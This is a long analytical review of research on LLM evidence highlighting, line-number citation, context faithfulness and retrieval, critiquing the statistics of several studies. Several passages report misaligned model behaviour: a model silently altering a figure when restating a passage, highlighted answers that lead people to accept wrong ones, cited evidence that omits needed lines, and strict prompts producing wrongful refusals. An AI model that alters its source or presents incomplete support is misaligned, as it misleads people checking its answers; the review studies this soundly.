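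## Marking facts in the text, and what it does to people who check answers

To check an answer, a reader has to match each claim to the passage behind it, which is slow even when the answer cites its sources. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tried to speed this up with Highlighted Chain of Thought, a prompt that has the model tag the same facts in the text and in its answer. Software then shows matching tags in matching colours. The models became slightly more accurate and readers checked answers much faster, but readers also accepted more wrong answers.

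### Tagging the question and the answer

The model starts by rewriting the whole question, including any supporting text, with numbered tags around the facts it needs. For the deposit question, it might write:

```
The landlord returns the deposit <fact1>within 30 days of the
end of the tenancy</fact1>. Either side may end the tenancy early
by giving <fact2>two months' notice</fact2>. The tenant gives
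notice on <fact3>1 June</fact3>. By what date must the landlord
return the deposit?
```

It then answers, and reuses the tags:

```
<fact2>Two months' notice</fact2> from <fact3>1 June</fact3> ends
the tenancy on 1 August. The landlord then has <fact1>30
days</fact1>, so the deposit is due by 31 August.
```

The two dates the model worked out have no tags, because tags are only for facts in the text. A phrase counts as a key fact if the question can't be answered without it.

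A model can change the text when it rewrites it. One passage said that 1,003 Korean immigrants had sailed to Mexico, including 802 men and 231 women and children. Those figures don't add up, and Llama 3.1 70B changed 231 to 201 in its rewrite, which made the total correct. It then used the new figure and got the answer wrong. A reader who checked the answer only against the rewritten passage would not notice the error.

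Nguyen and colleagues tested the prompt on 22 tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, although GPT-4o has results for only 14 of the tasks. Every prompt contained eight worked examples. The chain-of-thought prompt they compared it with had the same eight questions and answers without tags. The average gains were:

| Task group | Number of tasks | Gain over chain-of-thought (points) |
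|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 | 2.6 |
| Question answering and reading comprehension | 5 | 2.6 |
| Logic | 5 | 2.5 |
| Hard or long questions | 5 | 2.0 |
| Altered puzzles and mathematics problems | 3 | 11.4 |

The altered puzzles look like well-known ones but have a detail that changes the answer. In one, the task is to find the heavier of twelve coins with a balance, but according to the text, all the coins are identical. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model began planning weighings anyway, which is the same kind of error as the one with clause 8 of the lease. With tags, it answered that no coin is heavier.

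The 11.4-point gain is based on an arithmetic error. The table gives Gemini 1.5 Pro's average without tags as 40.5, but its three scores average 50.0. Correcting this reduces the gain to 9.0 points. The question sets also seem to be very small. The published percentages fit sets of 80, 34 and 50 questions. If those sizes are right, the largest gain, 18 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash, is a difference of nine questions.

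On two sets of very long questions, the average gains were only 0.5 and 1.75 points, and Nguyen and colleagues see no significant advantage there. In the set with the larger gain, questions averaged 3,244 tokens but the rewritten versions averaged only 608, so the model must have left out most of the text it was supposed to repeat, which may explain the small gains. The method therefore looks unsuitable for long contracts, where people most need help finding the evidence.

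### Repeating the question without the tags

A model that repeats a question before answering may do better even if it tags nothing. Nguyen and colleagues separated the effect of repeating the question from the effect of tagging facts, using four models and up to 400 questions from each of six datasets. The averages below are calculated from their scores for each model.

| Prompt | Mean accuracy (%) |
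|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 81.5 |
| Repeat the question | 83.2 |
| Repeat it, with tags in the question only | 83.2 |
| Repeat it, with tags in the answer only | 83.3 |
| Repeat it, with tags in both | 85.6 |

Repeating the question raised the average by 1.7 points. Tagging only the question or only the answer added almost nothing more, but tagging both added another 2.4 points. This suggests that the link between question and answer is what helps, and it doesn't really support the paper's conclusion that each component contributes independently.

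Even that 2.4-point gain depends a lot on one set of algebra questions, AQUA. Without AQUA, tagging in both places adds 1.6 points over repetition alone. On AQUA, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83% with chain-of-thought prompting, 70% when it repeated the question, and 89.5% with the full method. Differences that large may reflect the form of the replies as much as the reasoning, since one model's chain-of-thought replies gave no answer to 7.7% of the AQUA questions.

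The tags in the worked examples don't have to link the right phrases for the method to help. When Nguyen and colleagues moved the tags in the example answers to random phrases, accuracy fell by 2.1 points on average but stayed 1.2 points above chain-of-thought prompting. They suggest that the models still tagged sensible phrases in new questions. Smaller models gained nothing from the method. Llama 3.1 8B often repeated the worked examples instead of answering, including on 16% of the questions in one set.

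### What the hallucination score measures

The abstract also says that tagging reduces hallucination. The main evidence is that Gemini 1.5 Flash's average hallucination score fell from 21.22 to 14.92 on five datasets. That score comes from SelfCheckGPT, which is based on the idea that a model's answers to the same question vary more when it is making them up. The model answers the question several times, and a second model, here GPT-4o, judges whether the other answers support each sentence of the original one.

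The score therefore measures agreement between answers and doesn't use the supplied text. A model that misread the lease's 30 days as 14 every time would get a perfect score. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the method mainly measures consistency. The tagged prompt did make the model more consistent. On a set of ordering puzzles, the share of questions on which five runs all gave the same answer rose from 51% to 62%.

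In a second check, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for specific errors in each reply. For the arithmetic and logic questions, it looked for bad calculations and bad reasoning. For the two reading sets, it looked for statements that contradicted the text or ignored something important in it, which is much closer to groundedness. The share of replies with such an error fell from 80% to 74% on one reading set and from 14.5% to 14% on the other. Tagging may therefore make answers a little better grounded, but the evidence is far weaker than the headline figure suggests.

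### Highlights for the model to read

Instead of asking the model to tag the facts, software can mark them before the model answers. Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *SELFELICIT*, chose what to mark by reading the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Their method, SelfElicit, works as follows:

1. The model reads the context and the question and generates a single token.
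2. For each sentence, software averages the attention to its tokens over the deeper half of the model's layers.
3. It puts markers around every sentence that scores at least half as much as the top one.
4. The model reads the marked context, with a note on what the markers mean, and answers.

The attention scores were good at identifying evidence. On HotpotQA, Llama 3.1's scores ranked a randomly chosen evidence sentence above a randomly chosen non-evidence sentence about 91% of the time. More surprisingly, the deeper layers attended much more to the evidence than to other text even when the model answered incorrectly.

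In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to name the South Australian city that contains the cricketer Walter Giffen's home suburb. The context says that Giffen was born in Norwood and that Norwood is a suburb of Adelaide. The model answered "Norwood" at first, and "Adelaide" once the software had marked the sentence about Adelaide. In cases like this, the model had in some sense already picked out the evidence but failed to use it. These failures are much like the misreadings that Elbakian and Carton found.

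The paper's subtitle goes too far in saying that a language model "secretly knows" where the evidence is. An evidence sentence usually shares names with the question, and a model could attend to it because of those names without having worked out why it matters. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that, in small open models, attention to the evidence fell from 0.51–0.77 in short contexts to 0.17–0.31 when the added text competed with the evidence. This drop predicted the loss of accuracy far better than text length did. The two papers' results are compatible because the evidence can receive more attention than the average sentence and still too little to determine the answer.

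Liu and colleagues also tested an evidence-extraction prompt. The model copied out the supporting sentences, software marked those sentences in the context, and the model then answered. They used six open models and four sets of questions, for 24 combinations. The table shows how many of these improved over a direct answer.

| How the evidence was chosen | Exact match improved | F1 improved | Time per question, Llama 3.1 8B |
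|---|---|---|---|
| The model copied it out | 13 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 1.67 seconds |
| SelfElicit | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 0.26 seconds |

A direct answer took 0.22 seconds. The "exact match" scores are often higher than the F1 scores, which the usual definitions don't allow, so they probably count any reply that contains the right answer as correct. If so, asking for copied evidence always made the replies closer in wording to the answer key, but made them right more often in only about half of the combinations. SelfElicit did better on both measures. But it needs access to the attention scores, so developers can't use it on models such as Claude or GPT. *Layers, Sinks, and Scaling* (2026) describes later versions for models that read images as well as text.

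Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs*, avoid that restriction by training a separate small model to place the markers, leaving the answering model unchanged. During training, the highlighter marks the same text in four different ways, the answering model responds to each version, and training reinforces the markings that led to better answers than the others. This method doesn't require anyone to label the evidence. The highlighter may mark at most 15% of the text in the question-answering tasks.

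Marking evidence in the text raised Qwen3-14B's exact-match score on HotpotQA from 55.6% to 60.6%. Marking random passages instead lowered it to 52.1%, so the choice of what to mark matters. Giving the model only the marked passages also lowered it, to 52.5%. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that can't be answered from the text, marking evidence raised the score from 58.6% to 66.1%.

The benefit shrinks for stronger models and longer texts. GPT-5 mini, which was not used in the training, improved on HotpotQA by only 1.1 points. Qwen3-14B's gain fell from 5 points to 2 when irrelevant documents were added to bring the input to 32,000 tokens. In a shopping task, Li and colleagues asked five other models to highlight the evidence themselves before answering. This helped all five, but less than the trained highlighter did.

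Li and colleagues suggest that people can read the marks as a rationale for the answer. But on HotpotQA, the highlighter marked only about 72% of the text that human annotators had labelled as evidence, so a person who read only the marks would miss the rest. That figure also doesn't measure whether the model based its answer on the marked passages.

### Faster checking and more accepted errors

In their user study, Nguyen and colleagues tested how highlights affect readers. They took 120 tagged replies that several models had given to arithmetic problems and reading questions. Half of the replies were right and half were wrong. They made a plain version of each reply by removing only the tags, then randomly assigned 63 university students to see either highlighted replies or plain ones. Each student judged ten replies as correct or incorrect, with at most two minutes for each and no scratch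 paper or outside help.

| | Plain | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per reply | 62.38 seconds | 47.26 seconds |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 78.82% | 84.48% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 72.21% | 54.83% |

Highlights cut checking time by about a quarter. They also raised the share of wrong answers that students accepted from 28% to 45%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that highlights tend to make people believe an answer is right.

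The harm is better established than the gain in accuracy. If the reported spreads are standard deviations across students, and the two groups were about the same size, the 17-point loss on wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors. The 6-point gain on right answers is less than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

The scoring rule may exaggerate both differences. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded the verdict as "incorrect". Students with plain replies were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. Running out of time on a wrong answer earned them credit for catching an error they may not have seen, and running out of time on a right answer lost them a mark. The researchers also dropped verdicts that took less than five seconds, which removes some careless guesses but perhaps also some cases where students trusted the answer immediately.

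Models are usually right more than half the time, so Nguyen and colleagues estimated the effect for realistic error rates. Let p be the share of answers that are right. Highlights add 5.66 points of accuracy on those and take away 17.38 on the rest, so they help overall if

5.66p > 17.38(1 − p),

that is, if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Most of their datasets meet that condition, and they estimate an average improvement of 3.3 points, part of which comes from the tagged answers being right more often to begin with.

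This estimate treats rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one as equally bad, but people check answers mainly to catch errors. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 90 are right. Going by the study, readers of plain replies would wrongly reject about 19 right answers and accept 3 wrong ones. Readers of highlighted replies would reject 14 right answers and accept between 4 and 5 wrong ones. They would be more accurate overall, at 82% against 78%, but would miss more errors. Someone who accepted every answer unread would score 90% while catching no errors, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well people check.

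### Why the highlights mislead

One of the wrong answers that students accepted was about a football report in which the kicker Garrett Hartley made field goals of 46 and 19 yards in the fourth quarter, and then a 37-yard one to end the game. The model highlighted the 46 and the 19 and answered two, but the correct answer is three. Both highlighted facts are relevant, and a student who checked them would find them in the text. The model left out the 37-yard field goal, which is in a sentence it did not highlight.

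In another, someone has £90 towards a festival that costs £420 (the currency is changed here), and a club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model highlighted all the right facts but didn't subtract the club's £84, so it gave the shortfall as £330 instead of £246. In a third, it multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 rather than 4,097. The colours can't reveal either mistake because they only link facts in the answer to facts in the text.

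Omissions are hard to notice even without highlights. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's reasoning about the morality of a pictured situation, sometimes with an error added. Participants reported an error in 69% of the reasoning chains with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the chains that had none. Those who agreed with the model's verdict tended to report fewer errors. Moral judgments are very different from lease terms, but the missing 37-yard field goal is the same kind of error as a missing step.

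Other experiments suggest that showing evidence doesn't have to create misplaced trust. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI answers using the full document, passages from a simple keyword search, or a language model's explanation of whether the claim had support. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, at comparable quality. They were also fast with the explanations, but they relied on them too much and became less accurate.

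*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants could open two passages beside the AI's verdict. They treated these passages as more important than anything else on the screen. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that covers the same experiment, reports that 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim and only three opened none. Explanations did not increase over-reliance in this experiment, and participants often used the passages to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

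A likely reason for the difference is that a passage from a search leaves the reader to decide whether it supports the claim, whereas a model that highlights facts in its answer has already made that connection. The highlights also draw attention to the facts the model used and away from those it missed. This is a guess, because none of these experiments compares highlights with plain passages on the same answers. If it is right, a tenant would do better to see sentences 4 and 5 in their place in the lease than only the coloured words "30 days".

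Having another model check the answers doesn't solve the problem either. Nguyen and colleagues had six models judge 500 replies with and without tags, and the tags made some models better at catching wrong answers and others worse.

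## Frontier models asked to cite line numbers

The students who accepted "two field goals" instead of three saw real evidence, but part of it was missing. Scoring the answer and the evidence together can catch that kind of error. In October 2026, Banerjee and colleagues scored thirteen models this way on texts of 10,000 to a million characters. They prompted the models to give line numbers and then the answer, a method they call evidence-based generation.

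In the main example, line 1,284 of a long text reads "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years." The question is which character cannot eat brandade, a dish made with salt cod. The correct reply is 1284 followed by "Stuart". An ordinary test would accept the name alone, but under the joint score, a model that answers "Stuart" and cites line 900 fails.

The model writes the line numbers before its answer, so they could influence it. But a line number doesn't repeat the sentence, so citing it doesn't bring the word "vegan" any closer to the answer. If citing helps, this is more likely because the model has to find the line than because the evidence ends up near the answer.

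Ten of the models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other three are open models: GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-5.2 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Different experiments used different models, and the newest two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, were used only in a test on research papers. The thirteen do not include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which *RiskReason* (2026) dates to September 2026, and nobody seems to have published a line-citation test of either yet. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as staying focused across millions of tokens, but it was describing long tasks, not reporting a measurement of citations.

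### Did citing raise accuracy?

The easier of the two main tests uses invented facts. One line says that Himalaya Inc. launched a wearable called FitBand, another says that Himalaya Inc. is based in Mumbai, and the question asks which wearable came from a Mumbai company. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 98% at every length, with or without citations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93% to 100% up to 700,000 characters. Citing had no measurable effect, but the high scores left little room for improvement.

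The harder test hides a sentence like the one about Stuart in text from books. A one-hop question might ask who cannot eat fish-based meals. A two-hop question might ask who cannot eat brandade, so the model also has to know that brandade is made with fish. Banerjee and colleagues report that citing line numbers raised the accuracy of the Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points in texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters.

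In the full results, Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse with citations, by 9 points at 600,000 and 700,000 characters and by 19 at 900,000. The Sonnet models have no scores beyond 700,000 characters. Each score is also based on few questions, because four versions of the hidden sentence in four positions give 16 questions of each type. A gain of 9 points is three more right answers out of 32, and a gain of 19 is six more.

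The table averages the published scores over all the lengths, which gives steadier figures. It covers the two-hop questions, where there was more room to improve.

| Model | Lengths tested | Answer only (%) | With citations (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 59.4 | 74.5 | +15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 74.2 | 88.3 | +14.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 71.4 | 79.2 | +7.8 |
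| o3-mini | 12 | 46.4 | 49.5 | +3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 55.4 | 54.2 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15 | 93.3 | 88.8 | −4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 15 | 97.9 | 92.5 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 84.4 | 61.9 | −22.5 |

The gains for Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash look real because neither model did worse with citations at any length. But the average change over all eight models is only about one point. Banerjee and colleagues describe GPT-OSS-120B as showing no benefit, but it lost 27 points on average at lengths up to 100,000 characters. These figures also depend on just two facts, that someone is vegan and that someone is lactose intolerant, so other facts might produce a different ranking.

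The two prompts differ in more than the request for line numbers. The answer-only prompt allows "strong, logical inferences", while the citing prompt tells the model to use only the context and to answer "NA" if the context doesn't contain the answer. The text never mentions what brandade is made of, so a model that follows that instruction literally should answer "NA" and get no credit. At 10,000 characters, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 50% to 6% on the two-hop questions, which may well be because it answered "NA" in cases like this. The restriction probably lowers scores for the citing prompt on these questions, which makes the gains for Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash more impressive. It also means the table doesn't isolate the effect of citing.

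In a test on news articles, the two prompts differ by one sentence and the extra field for line numbers. Answering each question requires two to four facts from different articles. The context contains those articles plus 20 others, about 241,000 characters in total.

| Model | Questions | Answer only (%) | With citations (%) | Answer and all evidence right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 82 | 86 | 28 |
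| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 68 | 82 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 80 | 78 | 28 |
| GLM-5.2 | 200 | 88 | 88.5 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 75 | 54 | 2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 200 | 75.5 | 48.2 | 5.5 |

Sonnet 4.5's gain of 14 points amounts to seven questions, while GPT-OSS-120B lost 42 right answers and Nemotron lost about 55, so the losses are better established than the gains. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to answer and cite at the same time. That seems right, so asking a small or cheap model for citations may make its answers less accurate.

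### Citing compared with reasoning

Citing may help only because it makes a model do some work before it answers. Banerjee and colleagues ran two more prompts relevant to this possibility on the book questions. One asks for up to three sentences of reasoning and then the answer, without citations. The other asks for the reasoning, the line numbers and the answer.

Models asked to cite line numbers still benefit from reasoning when a question needs an inference. Adding reasoning to the citing prompt raised accuracy on two-hop questions by 12.3 points on average. All ten models tested improved, with gains ranging from 2.4 points for GPT-4.1 to 25.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On one-hop questions the average gain was 2.2 points, and three models got worse.

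Reasoning without citations did better still, beating the plain citing prompt by 27.2 points on two-hop questions and 8.5 on one-hop questions. Subtracting one comparison from the other suggests that, once a model was reasoning, adding the citation instructions lowered scores by about 15 points on two-hop questions and 6 on one-hop questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two-hop drop was about 45 points.

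Banerjee and colleagues don't make this subtraction, and they warn that the first comparison is between whole prompting strategies. The likely cause is again the instruction to use only the context, which the reasoning prompt without citations leaves out. Both reasoning prompts, but not the plain citing prompt, include a hint that the model may need to infer the answer, so some of the 12.3 points may come from that hint. A cleaner experiment would keep the hint and the context-only instruction the same in every prompt and vary only the reasoning and the citations.

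How much reasoning helps also depends on the model and the task. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test on long online discussions, chain-of-thought prompting raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 60.0 to 66.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 45.7 to 54.0. GPT-5 gained only 2.4 points, and GPT-OSS-120B, which gained more from reasoning than any other model on the book questions, lost 2.1. Training may combine reasoning and citing better than a prompt does. *REFACT* (2026) trains models to restate and cite facts as they reason, and reports better answers on long texts without needlessly long reasoning.

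### Right answers with a line missing

Another version of the book test puts the missing knowledge into the text. A second line now explains that brandade is a fish-based dish made with salted cod, and a complete reply has to cite both lines. The rates (%) at which the models cited each line were:

| Model | Line about the person | Line about the food |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 99.8 |
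| GPT-5 | 95.1 | 98.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 | 80.8 |
| o3-mini | 54.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6 | 21.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1 | 29.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 11.8 | 6.5 |

Some of the low figures that Banerjee and colleagues treat as failures to find or credit evidence may not be failures. Sonnet 4.5 can very probably define brandade without the text. If it combined that background knowledge with the line about Stuart, citing only that line accurately reports what the answer was based on, as the prompt requires. The reply would have good explanation faithfulness but an evidence recall of 1/2.

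The FitBand questions give this reading some support, because no model can know from training where an invented company is based. At 10,000 characters, every frontier model tested gave the right answer and cited both lines in at least 98% of trials. But those texts were short, and their irrelevant facts were easy to tell apart from the relevant ones. Memory also can't explain why o3-mini so often left out the line about the person, since a model can learn who is vegan only from the text.

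Whatever the reason a model omits a supporting line, the person checking the answer has to find it. If a model answers "31 August" to the deposit question and cites only the sentence about the 30 days, the tenant still has to look for the notice period.

The same gap appears with ordinary text, in the news questions. When asked for citations, the three proprietary models answered 78% to 86% of these questions correctly, but they both answered correctly and cited all the evidence for only 8% to 28%. According to Banerjee and colleagues, the models often cited only one of two needed facts. The scoring is strict, since failing to cite even one fact out of four counts as a failure. News articles also repeat each other, so a model may sometimes have cited a sentence that supports the answer but isn't in the key. Elbakian and Carton suspected the same of research articles. The real share of well-supported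 answers is therefore probably higher than the table suggests, but it would have to be much higher to match the accuracy.

Software can fill some of these gaps after the model has answered. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* reports that matching passages to the finished answer raised the F1 score for finding the right evidence from 12.8 to 61.9 on a set of long-answer questions.

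### When the text contradicts what the model knows

Banerjee and colleagues replaced the line about the food with a false one to see whether models follow a text that is wrong. In one version, falafel contains minced lamb, and in another, black coffee is made with steamed milk. A model that follows the text should conclude that the vegan cannot eat the falafel.

Average answer accuracy fell from 76.2% with true facts to 69.2% with false ones, and the joint score, which requires a right answer with full evidence, fell from 49.9% to 44.0%. Sonnet 4.5 lost about 16 points of accuracy, while Gemini 3 Flash lost none. The gap between the two average scores narrowed from 26.3 points to 25.2, which doesn't support Banerjee and colleagues' conclusion that contradiction widens it. The gap did widen for some models, such as GPT-4.1, whose joint score fell by about 13 points.

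The test may also be too easy. If only one character in the book has a dietary restriction, that character is the obvious answer to any question about who can't eat something. A model could name the vegan without using the line about lamb, so a right answer is weaker evidence than it seems that the model followed the text.

How firmly a model holds on to a fact seems to matter. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measured this by asking each question in seven different wordings, with no text supplied, and grouping the answers that agreed. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the strength of the memory is

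S = Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

S is 0 when all seven answers agree and about −1.95 when they all differ. The researchers then supplied a sentence supporting a different answer and let the model choose between the remembered answer, the new one and "uncertain". Models kept the remembered answer more often when the memory was stronger. GPT-4 kept it 50% of the time on a set of common search questions and 13% of the time on a set with more obscure subjects.

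Repeating the evidence helped a lot. GPT-4 kept its remembered answer on only 20% of the search questions when the same sentence appeared twice, and on 11% when two paraphrases were added to the original sentence. Quote-then-answer prompts may help in the same way because they also make the evidence appear twice, although in this experiment the experimenters repeated it, not the model.

More recent models mostly follow the text they are given, even when it contradicts what they learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence, such as a wrong name for a film's director, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. These rates can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 50%, because Li and colleagues listed the answer learned in training as an option.

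Resistance reappeared when the conversation already contained the model's own answer. When the user then presented the false sentence as a new source, Sonnet 4.6 switched its answer 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Sonnet 4.6 switched for 95% of the obscure subjects but only 72% of the famous ones, and GPT-5.5's figures were almost the same. This is a reason to ask for evidence before the answer, since a model that has already answered is more likely to resist a source that contradicts it.

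The wording of the task mattered most. On 100 of the questions, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, with the same sentence in view, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%. So the instruction to use only the context, which is also part of Banerjee and colleagues' citing prompt, can get a model to follow the text over its own knowledge without requiring a citation. But these contexts were one sentence long, and the instruction may not work as well for one line in a million characters.

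A model's earlier wrong answer can lower its accuracy even when the text it is given contains the correct one. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) showed models their own mistakes and then gave them passages containing the correct answer. Nemotron 3 Nano's accuracy was 16.1 points lower with a confident earlier answer than with the same passages alone, and 32.9 points lower when the user insisted on the wrong answer. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell by 12.6 points when the user insisted, and on the questions it no longer got right, it declined to answer more often than it repeated the mistake.

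Memory can also influence an answer without supplying it. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, leaving the structure and the reasoning unchanged. All nine models they tested, including Sonnet 4.6, did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, and the largest drop on any type of question was 15.7 points. Yet the models rarely gave the original, memorised answer. Models seem to reason better about familiar material even when they aren't recalling the answer. A private lease or contract is unfamiliar, so models may do worse on one than their scores on questions about famous people and places suggest.

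The measured effect of false input can depend on which model scores the output. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models write text from true and false data. With Kimi K3 as the judge, the texts based on false data scored 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge, the difference was three to four times as large.

### Evidence the search did not find

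Banerjee and colleagues tested how much needed evidence a search misses. They split 609 news articles into 6,296 chunks and ranked the chunks by similarity to each of 2,255 questions. The top ten chunks contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%. For questions that required an inference across articles, that second figure was 8%.

The gap arises because a question can need several facts, and retrieval has to find all of them. On a sample of 50 questions, the top ten chunks contained about half of the facts needed. If each fact had an independent 50% chance of being retrieved, both facts would be present for a quarter of two-fact questions, and all four for 6% of four-fact questions. In the sample, all the facts were present for 28% of the questions.

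GPT-5 nevertheless answered 60% of that sample correctly from the top ten chunks. It must have reached many of those answers by guessing, from memory, from incomplete evidence, or from passages that the key doesn't list. The 28% therefore limits how many answers can be fully supported, but not how many can be correct.

Given the full articles, GPT-5 scored 86%, Sonnet 4.5 82% and Gemini 3 Flash 78%. Given the top ten chunks from a search, they scored 60%, 48% and 44%. These gaps overstate how much searching lowers scores, because the full-text condition always contained the right articles and only 20 others, whereas the search had to pick from all 609. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this, but their title, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, is still too strong. When the evidence was certain to be there, the same three models both cited all of it and answered correctly at most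 28% of the time, so they were still far from reliable at reading and citing.

The comparison on research papers is fairer, because both methods drew on the same eleven papers. On the 38 answerable questions, five models scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) when given the full papers than when given three retrieved paragraphs presented in the better of two ways. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with three small open models on another long-text benchmark, where F1 was 0.025 to 0.041 higher with the full text. Du and colleagues showed that long inputs lower accuracy, but missing evidence lowered it more in these tests.

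Better search recovers part of the loss. The questions about research papers often identify a paper only by its author or a few words of its title, which a paragraph from the middle of the paper doesn't contain. When Banerjee and colleagues added the title to every paragraph before ranking, the share of questions with all their evidence in the top ten rose from 43.5% to 61.0%. In the book test, they had a second model reorder the search results by relevance, which reduced the number of chunks needed to guarantee both facts from 920 to 149 at a million characters. For a single fact, the right chunk always ranked first.

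Sometimes the search tool could have found the passage, but the model never searched for it. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who married the publisher of *The North Star*, Frederick Douglass's newspaper. A model can settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and use its remaining searches on Nell's marriage. The proposed remedy makes the model keep a list of unanswered sub-questions and search for those.

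With one search tool, this reduced the number of wrong answers that lacked a needed passage from 383 to 274 in 1,000 questions. The total number of wrong answers fell only from 577 to 572, because more errors came from settling a sub-question too early or from giving up. Part of this shift reflects how Wei and colleagues classified errors. If the new system marked a sub-question as settled while a passage was still missing, they counted a reasoning error, but they usually counted the same mistake by the older system as missing evidence.

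Returning more results may not help either. In a separate experiment by Pagadala and colleagues, two search agents that had started from a wrong hint received 20 results per search instead of five. The share of relevant documents they found rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, well within the margin of error. The agents often didn't open the right page even when it was first in the list. Compared with adding an irrelevant passage to the context, adding the decisive one raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Even then, in 19 of 51 cases, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and never answered.

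## Strict instructions to use only the text, and wrongful refusals

In their citing prompt, Banerjee and colleagues told models to use only the context and to answer "NA" if it didn't contain the answer, which probably led some of them to give fewer correct answers. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (January 2026), Amirali Ebrahimzadeh and Seyyed Salili tested the effect of such an instruction directly by giving four models the same long story with and without an order not to make anything up. With the order, ChatGPT-5-mini invented much less, but it also missed many more facts that were in the story.

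### Invented facts in Balzac's novels

The story was Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, condensed to ten lengths between 10% and 100% of the longest text each model accepts. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili inserted made-up facts about the characters, so the models couldn't know them from training. Each quiz had 30 questions. Some asked for a stated fact, some needed an inference, and some tested whether the model would notice that the story had no answer. In the main test, the facts were all in one paragraph, at one of ten depths. Each model took 100 quizzes per prompt, one for each combination of length and depth.

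The ordinary prompt told the model to review the story and, if it didn't state the answer, to give the most logical one that follows from the text without new assumptions. The strict prompt added a step requiring the model to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the story neither stated nor implied the information. That step also prohibited any inference beyond the text and ended with "Don't make it up." Because the step added both a way to report missing information and a ban on inventing it, the experiment can't separate their effects. Both prompts restricted the model to the text, and neither left room for quotes.

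The table gives scores (%) with the ordinary prompt, then the strict one. Groundedness here, called faithfulness in the paper, measures whether the model avoided inventing an answer when the story didn't contain one.

| Model and text length | Extraction | Inference | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all lengths | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1,000,000 tokens | 99 → 97 | 98 → 99 | 86 → 86 |
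| ChatGPT-5-mini, all lengths | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 | 74.1 → 89.8 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini, 272,000 tokens | 89 → 72 | 88 → 68 | 73 → 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, all lengths | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 | 83.2 → 82.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 175,000 tokens | 68 → 67 | 48 → 48 | 78 → 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, all lengths | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 86.7 → 91.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, 128,000 tokens | 99 → 97 | 92 → 94 | 84 → 86.9 |

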